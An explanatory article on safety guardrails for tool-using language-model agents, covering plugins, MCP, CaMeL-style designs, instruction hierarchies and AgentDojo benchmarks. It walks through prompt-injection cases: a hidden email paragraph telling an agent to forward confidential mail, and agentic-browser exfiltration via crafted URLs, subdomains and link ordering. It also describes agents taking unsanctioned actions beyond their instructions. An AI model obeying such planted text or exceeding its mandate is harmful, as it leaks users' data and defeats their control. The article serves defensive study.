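# Safety guardrails for language models that use tools and the web

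## How language models act through tools, and what can go wrong

Guardrails for AI agents are measures that prevent, block or limit harmful actions by language models that operate other software. A language model on its own produces text. Since 2023 developers have connected such models to web browsers, email accounts, databases and payment systems, which the models can control with the text they write. A language model running in a loop in which it can call tools and act on what they return is usually called an agent. A person can decide what to do about a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may act on its own mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone can step in.

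Harm can start when an outsider hijacks the agent, a user misuses it, or the agent itself goes beyond its instructions. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have chosen most of the guardrails themselves, and people disagree about whether governments should set the standard instead. The guardrails all act on steps of the same loop, but some are part of the model, some are in the software around it, and some require a person to approve an action.

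### From text to action

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the launch post for ChatGPT's first tools, notes that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". The text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to follow them. That process is ordinary software, and its exchange with the model is shown below with a weather example from OpenAI's current guide for developers.

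1. A developer describes the available tools. Each description has a name, a plain-language account of what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool takes. The model's provider puts these descriptions into the prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template: a sentence telling the model that it has tools, then the definitions, then the developer's own instructions.
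2. A user asks about the weather in Paris. Instead of an answer, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool `get_weather` and gives "Paris" as the location.
3. The developer's software reads the call and looks up the weather.
4. The software sends the model the whole exchange so far, with the result (25 degrees) added at the end.
5. The model writes either an answer for the user or another tool call, and in the latter case the software goes back to step 3.

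"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*. The model receives only a tool's description and result, not the code behind it. For a few tools, such as web search, the loop is the same except that Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and a single request may then set off several searches before the developer's program gets anything back.

The model receives all its input as text in one context, including the user's request, tool descriptions and any web page a tool has just fetched. This is a large part of why hijacking is hard to rule out. However, a program always processes a tool call before the action happens, and the program's developer can have it refuse the call, change it or hold it for a person to review.

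How much protection this gives depends on how the developer uses it. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values their code already has. If the code has the order number, the refund tool should take no inputs and the code should supply the number, so the model can't pick the wrong order. Checking the form of a call gives much less protection. OpenAI's "strict mode" makes tool calls match their schema, so an email tool will reliably receive text in its recipient field, but that text might still name the wrong recipient.

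### OpenAI's plugins of March 2023

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on March 23, 2023. Plugins, which others call "connectors", are packaged tools that link the model to outside services. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, built the first ones. OpenAI hosted two of its own, a web browser and a Python code interpreter.

To make a plugin, a developer needed an API (an interface through which one program calls another), documentation for it, and a manifest file. OpenAI's sample manifest, for a to-do list manager, has ten fields, including a logo, a contact address, and a link to the API's documentation. It also has separate names and descriptions for humans and for the model. The description for humans is "Manages your TODOs!", and the one for the model is "An app for managing a user's TODOs". When a user enabled a plugin at the start of a conversation, its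 documentation was added to the model's context.

The two descriptions agree in the sample, but both are free text, and the format doesn't require them to match. A third party could therefore give the model text that the user would never see, in the same context as the user's request.

Before the launch, OpenAI had red teamers, people who attack a system on its developer's behalf, look for ways to abuse plugins. They found that plugins without safeguards could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse information they received. OpenAI published no counts, so the findings show that these abuses were possible, but not how often an attack worked or how much the safeguards helped.

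OpenAI's browsing plugin had the best-defined safeguard, which restricted it to GET requests, the type of message web browsers mostly use to fetch pages. The plugin could retrieve information but could not perform "transactional" operations such as submitting forms, which typically use another type of message, POST. OpenAI said the restriction reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them. This caution was right, because the address in a GET request can itself carry data to whoever runs the website. The browser also ran in a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's systems and showed users which sites it had visited.

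OpenAI ran the code interpreter's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what code can reach. The code had temporary disk space, capped resources and no internet access. OpenAI admitted that cutting off the internet made the tool less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

The last safeguard was a slow release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* reported that OpenAI, citing the new security risks, started with a waitlist and a small group of developers and paying subscribers. All ChatGPT Plus subscribers got access soon after, in May 2023.

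The GET restriction covered only OpenAI's own browser, which left a fairly large gap. Plugins from partners called the partners' own APIs. Zapier's plugin, available from the start, connected ChatGPT to other applications, including Gmail, so a model that could not submit a web form already had a way to reach someone's email.

### Which limits later products lifted

OpenAI replaced its first plugins with successors that could do more. From March 19, 2024, users could no longer start a conversation with a plugin, though they could continue existing conversations until April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum.

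OpenAI lifted the restriction on forms in January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented an agent that types, clicks and scrolls in its own browser. It could fill out forms, order products and make reservations, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025). OpenAI had kept these operations out of the 2023 browser. In July 2025 the company built Operator into ChatGPT.

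Connectors expanded too, mostly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to outside services. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Under MCP, the application that contains the model, such as ChatGPT, is the host. The outside service runs a server, which offers tools and their descriptions, and a small component in the host, the client, connects to it. A company can therefore build one server that works with several assistants. In 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to MCP tools of every kind under the name developer mode. ChatGPT's built-in tools had until then mainly read or fetched data (InfoQ, 2025), but now it could update tickets, start workflows and write to databases. In *ChatGPT Developer mode*, OpenAI calls the mode "powerful but dangerous" and warns of prompt injection, model mistakes that destroy data, and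 malicious servers that try to steal information.

MCP does not supply the guardrails. The draft specification published by the Model Context Protocol project lists sensible principles: hosts must get a user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and should distrust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. It then concedes that the protocol cannot enforce them. The wording is weak as well. By the specification's own convention, "must" creates a requirement only in capital letters, and the consent principles have it in lower case. An Internet-Draft at the IETF, the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards, describes the specification as having no normative security requirements at all. (Anyone may submit such a draft, so this is not the IETF's own verdict.)

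The host therefore has to do this work. In developer mode, ChatGPT by default requires confirmation before any write action (one that changes something), and OpenAI counts every tool as a write tool unless its server has labelled it read-only. This default is cautious, but it depends on a label the server supplies, and under the MCP draft, hosts should not rely on labels from servers they do not trust. A dishonest server could presumably mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

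Each developer now chooses whether to run code without internet access. Anthropic publishes ready-made schemas for tools that run shell commands, edit files and control a desktop or browser. These tools all execute in the developer's own application, so their internet access depends on how the developer has set up the machine. OpenAI also has plugins again, though the term is now broader. *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes bundles of written instructions and connected apps, some of which can run on the user's own computer.

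ChatGPT can pay for purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in its release notes on November 13, 2026. The user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, then authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent pays with a substitute credential that hides the real card number.

The limits on these tools have changed in kind, not simply loosened. The 2023 browser could not submit a form, whatever anyone told it. The 2026 products can, and the main protection is often a question to the user. Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, writes that the 2023 plugins had broad access once a user had installed them, whereas ChatGPT now asks before acting. (Timms co-founded a company that sells a ChatGPT plugin, so he has some interest in the comparison.) Users can turn many of these questions off. In June 2026 OpenAI let them choose whether connected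 apps always ask, ask before making changes, or ask only before important changes, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. Some apps also offer "Allow all actions", which OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes as carrying elevated risk. Each trade still needs its own confirmation, whatever permissions the user has saved.

### Three sources of harm

Suppose a user connects a mailbox to an agent and asks it to read each new message and draft a reply. ChatGPT can already run a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, and the permission it requests for Gmail covers reading, composing and sending, as Notebookcheck pointed out. So an agent asked only to draft replies may also be able to send them.

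A stranger sends an email to a mailbox handled by an AI agent. The visible part is a question about an invoice. Below it, in white letters on a white background, are instructions for any AI assistant handling the mailbox to find messages marked confidential and forward them to an outside address. The email's arrival starts the agent, and the software adds the full text, including the hidden instructions, to the model's context. The model may well disregard the instructions. If it doesn't, it writes tool calls to search for confidential messages and then forward them, and the software executes these calls like any others.

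This is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or email, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* defines it similarly. The attacker needed no password and never accessed the user's account directly. The mail service received valid requests from software the user had authorized.

Misuse is harm that the agent's own user intends. For example, an employee who is about to leave for a competitor could connect a work mailbox and ask the agent to collect everything confidential and forward it to a private address. The same messages would leave the company as in the hidden-paragraph example, but this time the agent would be doing what its user asked. The fraudulent emails that worried OpenAI's red teamers in 2023 are also misuse if the user wants to send them.

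In a third version, the user is honest and the email is harmless. An auditor emails a question, and the agent finds the answer in a confidential thread. The user asked only for draft replies, but the agent forwards the thread. This is an unsanctioned action, meaning one that goes beyond what the agent was asked or allowed to do, without an outsider directing it. The term covers both mistakes and cases where a model pursues its task by means that nobody approved. OpenAI's 2023 warning about "mistaken or misaligned actions" included both.

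Real cases can be harder to classify. A malicious MCP server can commit ordinary theft by keeping whatever data it receives, without hijacking the model, or it can use prompt injection by hiding instructions in its tool descriptions.

The tool call that forwards the message could be identical in all three versions of the story, but which guardrails can work depends on who wanted the message forwarded. Removing the agent's ability to send or forward mail stops all three. Training the model to disregard instructions inside emails helps against the stranger but not against the employee, who gives instructions in the proper place. Whether a confirmation step helps depends on who is answering. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer opened the details, read the exact email ChatGPT proposed to send, and clicked Allow. An honest user who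 takes that much care would probably notice a strange address, but the departing employee would click Allow anyway.

### The main kinds of guardrail

Developers usually combine several of the following:

- Trained resistance comes from training the model itself to refuse harmful requests and to disregard instructions that turn up in emails, web pages and other tool results.
- Classifiers are separate models that label inputs, outputs or proposed actions as acceptable or not, so that the surrounding software can block the bad ones.
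- Limits on access restrict what an agent can reach at all, through sandboxes or through least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its present task needs.
- Confirmations pause the agent until a person approves a particular action.
- Monitoring keeps watch on what agents do, so that the developer or the user's organization can step in, sometimes only after the act.

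## What can be guaranteed by the design of the system

An agent without a tool for sending mail cannot send mail, and this is clear without testing. Guardrails of this kind rest on reasoning about the system's structure, so they hold even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which test results cannot guarantee. But the reasoning covers only what the designer wrote down, and it assumes that the surrounding software works as described.

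### One stream of text

A language model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In the mailbox example, that sequence holds both the user's request and the stranger's hidden paragraph. Developers put markers between them and train the model to give the user's words more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and no mechanism outside the model's training makes it treat the two texts differently.

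The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because he saw the same underlying problem. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank in it and supplying the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, even if it contains SQL.

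David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the post in December 2025. A model has nothing that corresponds to the blank, because it doesn't distinguish data from instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'". Security staff who think of prompt injection as another injection bug will expect a similar fix, and he thinks there is a good chance that none will ever come. He and Willison agree about the cause but disagree about what the name leads people to expect. The argument is about current models and doesn't prove that a secure model is impossible.

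David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can usually repair such a program, but he argues that they can't repair a language model. They should therefore assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call, and build limits that don't depend on a model's judgement. If the remaining risk is still too high, the job may not suit a language model.

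### Two rules about dangerous combinations

The simplest such limits restrict which abilities one agent may have at the same time. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three abilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which credits the trifecta as an inspiration, lists three similar properties. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of them within a session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

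| Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | The mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Exposure to untrusted content" | A: "can process untrustworthy inputs" | Anyone can send the user an email |
| "Access to your private data" | B: "can have access to sensitive systems or private data" | The agent can read the whole mailbox |
| "The ability to externally communicate", by any route that lets stolen data out | C: "can change state or communicate externally" | The Gmail permission includes sending |

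The sets differ most in the last row. Willison is concerned with theft, so his trifecta doesn't cover an agent that can read mail from strangers and delete messages but can't send anything out, even though an attacker could get it to empty the mailbox. Meta's Rule of Two does cover this agent, because its third property includes any change of state.

They also differ on how to handle an agent that has all three. Willison tells users to avoid the combination entirely. He is writing for people who mix tools from different suppliers and thinks no vendor can protect them. Meta is writing for developers and allows all three under supervision, meaning human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Much of the protection then depends on the person who approves.

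The mailbox agent fails both tests. Meta works through almost the same case and gives three solutions. The agent could process mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run without access to anything sensitive, which removes B. Or it could send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. A user who wanted only drafts would lose very little with the human check, since the agent would save each reply for the user to send. Removing A would make the agent ignore most new mail, and removing B would keep it from consulting old mail.

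Neither rule does much about the other two sources of harm. An agent that reads only colleagues' mail has B and C, which the Rule of Two permits, but it could still forward a confidential thread to the wrong colleague. Meta lists agent mistakes and spam among the things its rule doesn't cover. An agent with A and C can send spam without access to private data.

### Separating the planner from the reader

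Both rules treat the model as a single unit that either reads hostile text or doesn't. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) revisits a design Willison proposed in 2023, which splits the model in two. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model handles the results only by name, so it can have the software display `$email-summary-1` without reading the summary.

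This design protects the choice of actions, but not the data that goes into them. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out this flaw and built CaMeL to fix it. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a custom interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before the system fetches any untrusted text. The interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and with the people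 who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (an ordinary Python function) checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

The mailbox example shows what each part contributes. To make the test harder, suppose the user wants the agent to send its replies as well as write them, and to draw on earlier correspondence. The planner might produce this:

```
1  email  = get_new_email()
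2  topic  = ask_quarantined("What is the sender asking about?", email)
3  thread = search_mailbox(topic)
4  reply  = ask_quarantined("Answer from this thread.", email, thread)
5  send_email(recipient=email.sender, body=reply)
```

The new email is the stranger's, with its hidden order to find and forward confidential messages.

- **Line 1.** The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as coming from an outside sender. The planner has already finished, so the hidden paragraph can't add a step. The program never forwards anything, and that part of the attack has failed.
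- **Line 2.** The quarantined model reads everything, including the white text. Assume that it falls for the attack completely. It has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a bad answer, such as "confidential" as the topic. The answer inherits the email's tag.
- **Line 3.** The search runs on the attacker's word and finds the confidential messages. A policy could forbid this, but searching one's own mailbox harms nobody yet, so a designer would probably allow it. The messages carry a tag that lists who may read them.
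- **Line 4.** The reply now contains confidential text. It carries the tags of both the email and the thread.
- **Line 5.** The policy for `send_email` compares the recipient with the permitted readers. The stranger isn't one of them, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user.

Without the tags, line 5 would have sent confidential text to the stranger, even with two models. The tags prevent this even if the quarantined model follows malicious instructions. They also stop the agent from mistakenly answering an auditor's question from a confidential thread, but they do so even when the user would gladly have let the auditor see the answer. Willison's own example uses a simpler policy, under which the agent may write without approval only to known addresses. A mailbox with many new correspondents would then produce many approval requests, and he worries that users would start approving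 everything.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the departing employee asked it to collect the confidential messages and send them off, the planner would write a program to do so. Only a policy that the employer sets and the employee cannot change could stop this.

### What CaMeL costs

Several teams have run CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated settings such as a bank or a travel agency and plants injections in what they read. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 57 of its tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2% of them without any defense and 40.4% with CaMeL, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 63.2% to 28.1%. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded in the banking or Slack tasks on any of the five models tested, and at most a few percent did in the travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported similar results, with none of 629 attacks succeeding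 and CaMeL completing 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

Part of the loss comes from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks off and then on. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with them off. Many ordinary banking tasks involve paying an amount, or a person, that appears only in a file, and a strict policy forbids such payments.

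The rest comes from planning without seeing tool outputs. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output and work out its structure, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to parse output it will never see, so someone must document every tool's output format beforehand. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found this necessary for reasonable task completion, as CaMeL's own developers had, and describes it as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a company with a fixed set of tools, but less so for someone who keeps connecting new MCP servers. The completion figures also depend partly on how well the testers documented the tools.

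CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports that CaMeL took 12.95 times as long as an undefended agent on a subset of tasks.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES also separates the planner from the reader, labels every piece of data that enters the system, and checks a policy at each tool call. The main difference is that CaMeL's planner writes one program at the start, while FIDES calls its planner again at every step. Replanning suits tasks that can't be laid out in advance, but it can use many more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sends its planner the full history each time.

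The fixed loop makes FIDES easier to reason about. Its developers proved a noninterference theorem for it, which means that data with one label cannot influence results that the label rules protect from it. CaMeL has no comparable proof because its planner can write any program the restricted Python allows.

Garby and colleagues object that FIDES relaxes its guarantee in two places. It doesn't track secrets that leak through the path a program takes, as when an agent sends a harmless email only if a bank balance is high. It can also let answers with few possible values, such as yes or no, pass a policy that would stop longer text, on the reasoning that an attacker can't do much with a single yes or no. This is sensible, and the option was off in FIDES's own evaluation, but an auditor who looks at one run can't tell whether a yes was harmless or leaked information.

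### Checking where each argument came from

In 2026 several groups tried to keep most of this protection without a fixed plan. Their agents run in the ordinary loop and may read untrusted text, and the check comes at the end, on the individual arguments of a tool call. They check the arguments because many attacks don't change which tool is called. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, an attacker only has to change the account number. Li and colleagues point out that a guard that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish the altered payment from the one the user requested.

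ROPE, which Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, describe, starts from a fixed list of tools that change something and of the arguments that could do harm, such as a payment's recipient. For each task, a model that sees only trusted input decides where each of those arguments may come from. There are three acceptable origins:

- the user's own request and verified identity
- a source the user named, if the platform can authenticate it (a signed email from Alice, say, as opposed to an email that claims to be from Alice)
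- the user's protected records, such as the bank's log of past payments

When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary code checks that each guarded value appears in full in a text from an accepted origin. No model takes part in this step, so rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker. Ma and colleagues prove that if a value appears only in text an attacker could write, it never reaches an argument with an origin rule.

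ROPE reduces usefulness less than CaMeL does. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of tasks undefended. With ROPE, it completed 36.7%, and 0.3% of attack cases succeeded. However, the proof about guarded arguments doesn't guarantee that attacks fail. In the *AutoDojo* tests, which have the same lead author, 15.2% of the standard attack cases in the Slack tasks succeeded against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by ROPE.

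*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) drops the per-task model and relies on how tools structure the data they return. A mail tool returns the sender's address in its own field and the message as free text. SPILLWAY accepts a recipient if the user named it or if it came from such a field, and normally refuses an address that appears only in free text. This works at first in the mailbox example, where the agent can reply to the sender but cannot send anything to the outside address in the hidden paragraph.

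An attacker can easily get around this by asking for the confidential messages in the reply. The recipient passes the check because the attacker's own address is in the sender field. Lim and colleagues' proof assumes that attackers write only free text, but anyone who sends an email also fills in the sender field. They acknowledge that their guarantee covers where an action goes, not what data it sends. CaMeL's reader tags would catch this attack.

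SPILLWAY and ToolFence, Li and colleagues' system, also bring back a model's judgement for hard cases, which recovers some usefulness but gives up part of the guarantee. In ToolFence, an isolated model can approve a step that the original rules didn't foresee. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0%, but success on ordinary tasks fell by two percentage points and the running time was 1.63 times as long. In SPILLWAY, a model can allow a call that was initially refused. When Lim and colleagues switched off the filter that normally removes suspicious text, this model approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

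### Limiting what the agent can reach

Least privilege limits an agent to the access its task needs. Ordinary software accounts are poorly suited to this because they control who may enter a system, with little regard for the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized. For example, a mailbox agent may have permission to read, compose and send email. The developer can narrow that permission by giving the model a tool that saves drafts and no tool that sends.

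David C recommends a stricter version, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Whenever a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger can't search the user's mailbox, so an agent that has read a stranger's email couldn't either. This rule would stop the attack in line 3 of the plan above, but it would also prevent the agent from writing any reply that needs earlier correspondence.

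Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading a person's data on another. In an agentic browser, an agent uses the web on the person's behalf and can read every site where they are logged in. In January 2026, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, described attacks on several of these browsers, which it did not name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. In one attack, a page redefined "summarize" to mean carrying out the page's instructions. When a user asked for a summary, the agent opened a site where the user was logged in, read the name shown there, and then opened a web address containing that name.

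The firm's short-term advice is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's logins. It admits that this removes much of the convenience. For the longer term it proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every site and file whose content has entered the conversation, and the list would decide where the agent may send requests:

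- With nothing on the list, it may send them anywhere.
- With one origin on the list, it may send them only to that origin.
- With several, it may send none, since nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

This rule would have stopped the "summarize" attack, but it would also stop an agent from comparing two hotels' websites and then booking a room. It wouldn't protect the mailbox, because a webmail site is a single origin even when it displays emails from many strangers. Trail of Bits demonstrated a similar weakness on Instagram, where a malicious direct message led the agent to collect the names of the user's contacts. If the agent had a tool for interacting with the page, it could send those names through Instagram's own chat.

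Links need a separate check because opening one can leak data, as with the 2023 ChatGPT browser. An injected instruction only has to make the agent add a secret to the end of an address and open it. Checking where the address came from prevents most of these leaks. In one of Meta's examples, the agent can open only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructed itself. SPILLWAY similarly allows only addresses that the user named or an earlier read returned.

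Approving whole domains is weaker than checking full addresses. Trail of Bits got around a list of approved domains by putting secrets in made-up subdomains of Wikipedia. The page didn't need to exist, because looking up its name exposed the secret to anyone watching unencrypted traffic. A check on the full address can still leak data slowly if it accepts links from an attacker's page. The attacker could offer 26 ordinary links, one for each letter, and have the agent spell out a password by the order in which it opens them.

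### Where the guarantees stop

A guarantee covers only the policy that someone wrote, and complete policies are hard to write. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions, for example by imitating the marks that separate one record from the next. Without a defense, 49.1% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL's two models alone reduced this to 25.0%, and its usual tracking with explicit policies reduced it only to 23.1%. In a strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences between values, none succeeded. This shows that the method can work, but a developer who installs CaMeL and writes a reasonable set of rules would probably get a result closer to 23.1%.

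The rules do not cover some harms. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so it has no natural way to require that an agent close every incident ticket before it finishes. Their extension checks the whole plan for such requirements before anything runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as another gap. In the mailbox example, a hidden paragraph could make the quarantined model write a misleading draft, and the tags would not block it because the recipient is allowed to read it. The problem is worse for agents that work through a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that an advertisement imitating a cookie notice got past its own defenses.

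The tracking can also leak secrets. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it under a condition that depends on a secret. If the condition leads the program not to change the variable, it stays unmarked, but its value still reveals the result of the condition. CaMeL also retries after a failure, outside the part of the system that does the tracking. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and an attacker who can cause enough retries can collect these bits.

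All of these designs work by restricting what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That trade-off is good for a travel-booking service but worse for a general assistant, which people want because it can do things nobody planned for.

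The hardest case is a user who asks the agent to follow whatever instructions it finds in a text. One AgentDojo task is to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow its instructions precisely. With its policy checks off, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could call any tool the instructions named. The plan was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but it let whoever wrote the file control the agent. With the checks on, the agent is safe but can't do the task. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs against Garby and colleagues' system, which lets a plan declare certain data trustworthy. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make a payment as instructed there, and the attacker had rewritten the file.

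CaMeL isn't designed to stop such cases, and it's hard to see how it could, because the agent did what the user asked and only the meaning of the text could have revealed the attack. Such requests aren't unusual. For example, a website that emails a login code and asks for it on the next page is also giving the agent instructions.

Narrowing whom the agent obeys helps somewhat. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a message from Alice, the user has at least named a source, and a system like ROPE can check that the message came from Alice's account. But it can't check whether Alice wrote the instructions herself or pasted them from a stranger's email.

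## Benchmark tests of trained resistance and filters

Code can check that a message came from Alice's account, but judging whether its instructions look like hers requires reading them. Trained resistance and classifiers both depend on this kind of judgment. Nobody can prove that these defenses work, so the evidence for them comes from tests.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text in a model's context by source. The current version ranks the model provider's system message highest, followed by the application developer's message, the user's message, and tool outputs.

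*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rule for resolving conflicts between messages. The model starts with all possible responses and works through the messages from highest rank to lowest. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that satisfies the next message, the new set is B ∩ C, the responses in both. If no response is in both, the model ignores that message and keeps B. So if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model refuses.

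Taken literally, this rule applies only when instructions conflict. The hidden paragraph in the mailbox example doesn't conflict with a request for a draft reply, because the agent could write the draft and also forward the confidential messages. The hierarchy prevents the forwarding only if a higher-ranked message prohibits it, for instance with an instruction never to act on instructions in emails.

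OpenAI trains models to follow the ranking with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini easy tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" in an answer, while a second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini fail. The second model could see which messages worked, so its attacks became harder to resist as GPT-5-Mini improved. Short Python programs graded the responses. Because the tasks were easy, a failure nearly always meant that GPT-5-Mini had followed the wrong message.

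A model can score well in this kind of training by refusing everything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. After training, the model followed the higher-ranked message in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%, and in 88.2% of cases against human testers who adapted their attacks. It also reached the maximum score on OpenAI's internal, fixed test of injections in tool results. However, its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell slightly after training, from 71% to 66%.

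Developers can apply the same method to what agents read. The model gets a simulated web page containing a planted instruction and is rewarded for finishing the user's task without obeying that instruction. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic uses targeted reinforcement learning against injections in Claude, and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore injections in web pages and tool results. A variant in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains the model to reason, before it answers, about how a request relates to higher-ranked instructions. This lowered attack success by up to 20 percentage points.

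### Marking, scanning and checking

The easiest guardrail to add is marking untrusted text. Spotlighting puts special delimiters around everything a tool returns and tells the model to ignore instructions inside them. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result. Both leave the attack in the context and rely on the model to ignore it.

A classifier can instead scan the text before the agent sees it. In BrowseSafe, which is both a filter and a benchmark, the developer flags every tool that can return outside content. The classifier reads each flagged tool's raw result rather than an AI-written summary, which an attack could already have influenced. It splits long pages into chunks and blocks the whole page if any chunk looks malicious. The agent gets a placeholder explaining what happened, because it might otherwise treat the block as a tool failure and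 try again. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending borderline pages to a slower, more capable model.

A pre-execution check waits until the agent has proposed a tool call, so unlike a scanner, it can judge a page by what the agent is about to do with it. In *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the agent predicts at each step which tools it might need next. If it then proposes a different tool, ActGuard hides relevant passages that the agent has read, one at a time, to measure how much each had pushed the agent toward the unexpected tool over the expected one. If the tool was expected, ActGuard looks for the passages that supplied its arguments, such as an address. A verifier model judges the suspect passages, and the system masks any malicious ones and has the agent choose again. ActGuard therefore depends on a model's judgment, whereas ROPE uses ordinary code for its final check.

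### How a benchmark scores a guardrail

Most of these systems have scores on AgentDojo, which also supplied many of the figures for CaMeL. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal. The bank's 16 tasks and nine goals, for example, make 144 attack cases. The first version had 97 tasks and 629 cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

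After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see whether, for example, money moved to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. The pairing makes the benchmark look larger than it is, because the 629 cases contain only 27 different attacker goals. A filter that recognized all 27 could pass every case.

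Three measures matter most:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of attack cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.
- **Task completion under attack** is the share of attack cases in which the agent still finishes the user's task. AgentDojo also requires that the attack cause no harmful side effects.
- **False alarm rate** is the share of harmless items, such as pages or proposed actions, that the guardrail flags.

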